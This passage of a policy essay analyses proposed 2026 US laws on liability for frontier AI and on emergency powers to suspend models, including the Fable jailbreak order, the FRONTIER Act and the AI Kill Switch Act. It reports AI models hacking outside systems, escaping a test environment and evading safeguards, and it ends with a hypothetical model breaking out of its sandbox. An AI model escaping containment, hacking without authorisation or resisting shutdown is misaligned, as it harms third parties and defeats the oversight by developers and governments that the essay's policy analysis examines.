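Under the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, a business that deploys a system and substantially modifies it would take on a developer's liability. Contract terms that waive a customer's rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* adds that a deployer could ask to leave the case if the developer was available and solvent. If the developer was bankrupt, the victim might still be able to pursue the deployer. The firm also warns that the act would cover harm that occurred before its enactment, which raises due process questions. In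 late August 2026, PolicyRisk still listed the bill only as introduced.

Hawley returned to the subject that autumn, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked outside companies and government websites. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he proposed making AI firms liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, with criminal hacking penalties for both. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described the bill as forthcoming on the morning of 1 October. By that evening, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy had introduced it, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

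Hawley's bill is the closest in Congress to Gladstone's pairing of civil and criminal liability, but its standard is recklessness, which normally means knowingly disregarding a serious risk and is harder to prove than carelessness. If an AI agent crashed a hospital's systems, the hospital might win an ordinary negligence claim more easily than one under Hawley's standard. The bill would help most where existing law offers no claim, or where a federal rule would settle a dispute between state courts.

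Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the senators that the common law could adapt to new technology, and also urged them to adopt strict liability for developers. He was more doubtful about hacking prosecutions, because the government may have to prove intent and Congress wrote that requirement with human defendants in mind. Gladstone's proposed felony of defying an order to stop largely avoids this difficulty, because a prosecutor would need to show what the managers knew and did after receiving the order, rather than what the model intended.

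Senate negotiators were meanwhile discussing a broader bill with a duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Rozen's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (2026) reported a role for the federal courts. The proposal sounds like Gladstone's section 4.2.1, but a duty that the commerce secretary polices does not by itself entitle a victim to compensation.

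The draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Victims would lose very little if the final wording overrode only statutes such as SB 53, but they could lose their main route to compensation if it also overrode state negligence law. The FRONTIER Act also has penalties and a preemption clause. In October, a House Democrat circulated a draft meant instead to make it easier for injured people to sue AI developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

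### Weil's strict liability and Ball's protection

Gabriel Weil, the law professor whom AXRP interviewed in 2024, has made the most detailed case for strict liability. He argues that in a negligence case, a court looks for a specific precaution that the developer should have taken but didn't. With frontier AI there may be no such precaution, because nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. A developer could follow every accepted practice, release a model that does enormous damage, and owe nothing. Under strict liability it would have to pay anyway, so it would have a reason to look for better precautions, or to delay release until it found some.

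I find no easy reply to this where the system itself goes wrong.

A loss of control is the developer's own accident, and no one else is better placed to prevent it. Developer liability for misuse is harder to justify, because toolmakers do not usually pay for their customers' crimes. A developer that had to pay for all of them might also withhold a model that would mostly benefit other people.

Dean Ball's 2025 proposal would protect privately certified developers from tort suits over their customers' misuse. Its advantage is that an expert body can check a company's precautions before anything happens, whereas a jury sees them only after a disaster. However, certifiers would compete for developers' business, and could win it most easily by requiring less. Whether standards stayed high would depend largely on how readily the government withdrew a lax certifier's licence.

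Weil and Ball disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ball's proposed protection for developers covers misuse by customers, so Congress could adopt it and still impose strict liability when a model escapes its developer's control.

Gladstone offered developers who entered its third tier a similar trade, but with a different supervisor and narrower protection. Its plan would presumably have removed only strict liability, whereas Ball's would also protect developers from negligence claims when a customer's misuse caused the harm. If a customer used a certified model to attack a hospital, the victims' families could sue a careless developer under Gladstone's plan but probably not under Ball's. Ball's protection might not apply if the attackers had stolen the model's weights, because they would not be customers.

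### A loss larger than the company

Suppose a developer worth $20 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. A $500 million safeguard would halve that chance, reducing the expected damage from $10 billion to $5 billion. For society, the safeguard is worth ten times its price.

The developer's own calculation is very different because, even under strict liability, it cannot lose more than the $20 billion it has. The safeguard reduces its expected liability from $200 million to $100 million, and a company that cared only about profit would not spend $500 million to save $100 million. Negligence law gives a slightly stronger incentive, since a developer that installs the safeguard may escape liability altogether and save the full $200 million, but that is still less than the $500 million cost.

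Ball's bargain has the same limit. If the certifier requires the safeguard, the developer pays $500 million for protection from a liability worth $200 million to it, so it has no financial reason to volunteer. If the certifier does not require it, the developer may well volunteer, but the danger remains. Gladstone's third tier has this weakness too. Real companies also care about their reputations and about not killing people, but they have those motives with or without a liability law.

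Compulsory insurance would give the developer a financial reason to pay for the safeguard. If the law required $200 billion of cover, a premium that covered only expected claims would be $2 billion without the safeguard and $1 billion with it. Spending $500 million on the safeguard would therefore save the developer $1 billion in premiums. The insurer would also want to inspect the model, since its own money would be at stake.

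This works only if the insurer can tell a safer model from a more dangerous one, which is hard when the disaster has never happened. Insurers might refuse to sell $200 billion of cover at any price, in which case the requirement would amount to a ban on release. Even if a developer could buy the policy, it would leave most of a trillion-dollar loss uncovered.

Weil's other remedy is to make developers pay earlier, through punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. In the example, suppose the developer also has a 50% chance of causing a minor accident of the same kind. Punitive damages of $20 billion for that accident would cost it $10 billion on average, equal to the expected damage from the catastrophe. But a $20 billion award would take everything the company owns, and if the chance of a minor accident were only 5%, the award would have to be $200 billion. Courts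 also generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislators or judges would have to change the rule first.

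## Emergency powers over AI in 2026

Liability law can make developers more careful, but it cannot stop a system that is already running. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days after their launch. Congress had by then enacted none of the emergency powers Gladstone wanted. The two models had the same underlying abilities, but Fable, the public version, had more safeguards.

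The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred every foreign national from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

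Officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets a model past its safeguards. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated the jailbreak. He said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence.

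On 26 June, Commerce let roughly 100 vetted American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic promised to give federal authorities its future frontier models for testing before release. Maldonado (2026) objects in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that the two sides settled the dispute in private letters and published no standard for when the government would act again.

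### The law behind the order

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs an export licence and takes effect immediately, without the usual public rulemaking. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds. The first is a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers technology that might reach the military intelligence services of particular countries, such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for this order because it also covered Canadians.

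The order's legality depends largely on whether a foreigner who sends a prompt and gets an answer has received an export. Commerce had never treated access to an AI model that way, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the idea "a considerable stretch". The user never sees the model's weights or code, and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

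Commerce could respond that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, which is known as distillation. But the rules already exempt something similar. Giving a foreigner in the United States the machine-readable version of a program does not count as an export, even though an expert could, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it.

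In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests it doubted that existing law was enough. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never decide whether existing law was enough.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) complained that the company had received "no due process", whether or not the danger was real. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in a statute. Gladstone's proposal would not have guaranteed a hearing beforehand either, only a right to sue afterwards.

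Zvi argued in 2024 that a president could stop a dangerous system in practice without a new statute, and the June order supports him. But the lack of a statute made the response cruder. Export law concerns foreigners, so the order distinguished between users by nationality, although a jailbreak works equally well for Americans. Maldonado thinks officials should have described the jailbreak to Anthropic in confidence, set a deadline for a fix and escalated only if the fix failed. Even then, they could have started by restricting the model's ability to write exploits, or by limiting access to vetted users, as they eventually did with Mythos.

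### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, were seeking comments on a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Bullock thought it was the best federal framework yet but opposed it because it would have overridden too many state laws. On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte's office (2026) says they developed as part of the same framework. It would override state requirements for AI developers only on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and would not affect general laws such as negligence law.

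Bullock lists no emergency power among the draft's main provisions on catastrophic risk, so the sponsors seem to have added section 8 in the weeks between. By then OpenAI had also disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI.

Under section 8 of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model on a written finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The order could cover training, release to customers, or use inside the company, where the most capable models often run first. The risk must be present or impending, and must be a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three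 things:

- giving help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, before making the written finding. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too imminent. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and the secretary could not issue another on the same facts.

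The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. The government would have to hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. However, the secretary would choose the hearing officer and make the final decision.

After the hearing, or if the developer did not ask for one, the secretary could make the written finding and issue a 90-day final order. He could renew it any number of times, but each renewal would require a new finding. He would have to lift an order once the risk had passed. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

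Defying an order could cost $10 million a day. A company the size of Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, could afford to disobey for quite a while. The criminal penalty, up to ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order, is probably the stronger deterrent. It closely matches the felony Gladstone proposed for defying an order to stop.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. A court could block any other attempt. This restriction looks like a response to the Fable order, but it might not have prevented that order. Commerce based the order partly on the danger that foreign military intelligence would use the models, and could argue that this is a different ground from imminent catastrophic risk. If a court disagreed, Commerce would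 need to show a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage, which would be hard if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic said.

The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed that referral as the latest action in September, and there is no sign that the bill has moved since.

| | Gladstone's plan (2024) | Model bill (2024) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
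|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Federal officials | The president; the administrator alone at first | Secretary of Commerce |
| Trigger | Fast-moving incident that could irreversibly harm national security | National security risk from AI | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Measures | Suspend licences, halt capabilities, require precautions, general moratorium | The same, plus seizing weights, restricting hardware and a catch-all power | Suspend or restrict named models of a named developer |
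| Duration | No fixed limit known | Up to a year; only Congress can extend | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days |
| Remedy for the developer | Damages suit if the order was unjustified | Compensation for innocent parties, added in the 2025 rewrite | Hearing, then court review of a final order; no compensation |

The FRONTIER Act is narrower than both earlier proposals because it allows no general moratorium, but it is less generous to a developer that officials shut down by mistake. Its text does not mention Gladstone, and no drafter is known to have credited the plan. Bullock traces parts of the Great American AI Act to California's SB 53 instead. Many emergency laws let officials act first and hear objections later, so sharing this feature with Gladstone's plan is weak evidence of borrowing.

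### Three other ways to block a model

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a competing bill on the same day. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) links the bill's timing to OpenAI's disclosure, but the printed text is dated 13 July, so the sponsors had probably drafted it earlier. The bill does not mention Gladstone either.

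The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a system down after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include a system's unintended conduct causing ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. They also include a system resisting a shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or pursuing a goal nobody intended, even if no harm results.

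Under the Kill Switch Act, the secretary would have to wait for an incident, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the government act on a danger that had not yet caused one. The Kill Switch Act also sets no time limit on orders and gives no clear power to stop training. A company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request would count as refused if the secretary did not respond within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. Defying an order could bring penalties of $20 million a day, but not prison.

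The two bills would conflict if Congress passed both as written, because the FRONTIER Act would make a Homeland Security order based on imminent catastrophic risk unenforceable. Congress could easily fix this by adding a reference to section 8 to the other bill.

Politico published Anthropic's own draft on 16 October, after the company had circulated it confidentially in Congress. The Next Web reported that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to persuade a judge in June before Anthropic switched anything off. This would bring back the delay Gladstone wanted to avoid, though judges can issue temporary orders within hours when necessary. Officials would still need evidence they could present immediately, which they might not have in the first hours of an emergency.

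Shortly before the Fable order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that the government should be able to block models that outside assessors find unacceptably risky. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argued that it should also be able to block risky training. He also proposed mandatory risk assessments and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Most of these are ordinary rules that would apply before any emergency, and they might make emergency orders less necessary.

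### Objections and replies

The Fable order made it easy to imagine emergency powers being abused, because the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch for every American lab whenever a vulnerability surfaces. The FRONTIER Act would address this concern by requiring the secretary to put his reasons in writing, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders.

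I think that answer is too weak for the first 45 days, because no court could review a provisional order before a final one, except on a constitutional claim. A secretary with a grudge could shut a company down for more than twice as long as the nineteen-day Fable shutdown, let the order lapse, and never have to defend his evidence to a judge. Congress could fix this by allowing a quick court review after a week or two, or by paying for losses, as Gladstone suggested.

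The triggers are also vague. The FRONTIER Act gives figures for deaths and damage, but does not specify how likely the harm must be or how soon it must be expected to count as "impending". It is also unclear whether Anthropic's defence that other models could find the same flaws would succeed. Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But it still counts if the only other source is another AI model. A standard severity rating for jailbreaks, as Maldonado proposes, would make such disputes easier to settle.

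Some critics think the bills favour large firms. *The Manufactured 'Bipartisan' Push For An AI Kill Switch*, on thenote.app, summarises an article that makes this case against the Homeland Security bill, arguing that start-ups would struggle with rules that officials redefine every year. Officials would update the definitions annually, but the bill initially covers only companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology. The article also wrongly claims that the bill allows no judicial review.

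The FRONTIER Act reserves its most expensive duties for what Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, called "the handful of companies" at the top, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). But the act's emergency orders could apply to any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A 45-day suspension would hurt a start-up with one product more than a company with twenty.

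The early-warning system covers even fewer companies than the emergency power. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier to judge whether their precautions are adequate. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary. Smaller developers would file incident reports with a new Under Secretary for AI Security, who would have no explicit duty to pass them on. The Foundation for American Innovation explains that developers in the middle tier would need only an audit of whether they follow their own framework, so a company that followed a poor one could pass.

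*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* raises a more basic problem. The bill creates the under secretary's post but provides no general budget. By contrast, the Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing AI testing body. Congress often funds agencies in separate bills, so it could still fund the office. But Bullock argues that the government needs years to build this kind of expertise, and the secretary might have to judge an emergency before the office had hired anyone who could test a model.

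The government could not use either bill to recall a model whose weights are already public. A FRONTIER Act order would cover modified versions of a suspended model, but would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people knowingly acting with them. Maldonado therefore wants the government to evaluate open models before publication. Stolen weights present the same problem, although the bill would require the theft to be reported within 72 hours.

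### A model that escapes and harms nobody

Suppose a developer is testing how well a new model can hack. On Monday morning the model finds a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off system meant to contain it, and reaches the internet. It scans some outside servers but doesn't break into any of them. Engineers notice at noon and shut the model down.

Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control of a model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The developer would have until about noon on Thursday to report it to the under secretary. The developer could argue that a few hours outside a sandbox is not a loss of control, since the bill does not define the term, but being wrong could cost it $1 million a day. The separate 24-hour deadline for telling the police would not apply, because nobody faced imminent death or serious injury.

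To suspend the model, the secretary would need at least a preliminary determination that it posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Its escape alone would not be enough. A provisional order would seem justified if the model could disable hospital networks and the developer planned to repeat the test in the same sandbox on Friday, but the case for one would be weak if the developer had repaired the sandbox and disconnected it from the internet. The secretary could also restrict internal use to disconnected machines, which would remove most of the danger without stopping the research.

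Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the result would depend on whether the escape counts as part of the test. The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", so the developer would argue that it owed no report and the government had no power to intervene. Homeland Security could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the internet is not. If that argument succeeded, the developer would have 15 days to report, and the secretary could order a shutdown without showing a risk of catastrophe.

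If the developer's reading prevailed, the bill might not cover the OpenAI escape either. That would be awkward for Lieu, who cited unauthorised hacks by AI models as a reason to pass it this year (Ted Lieu's office, 2026).
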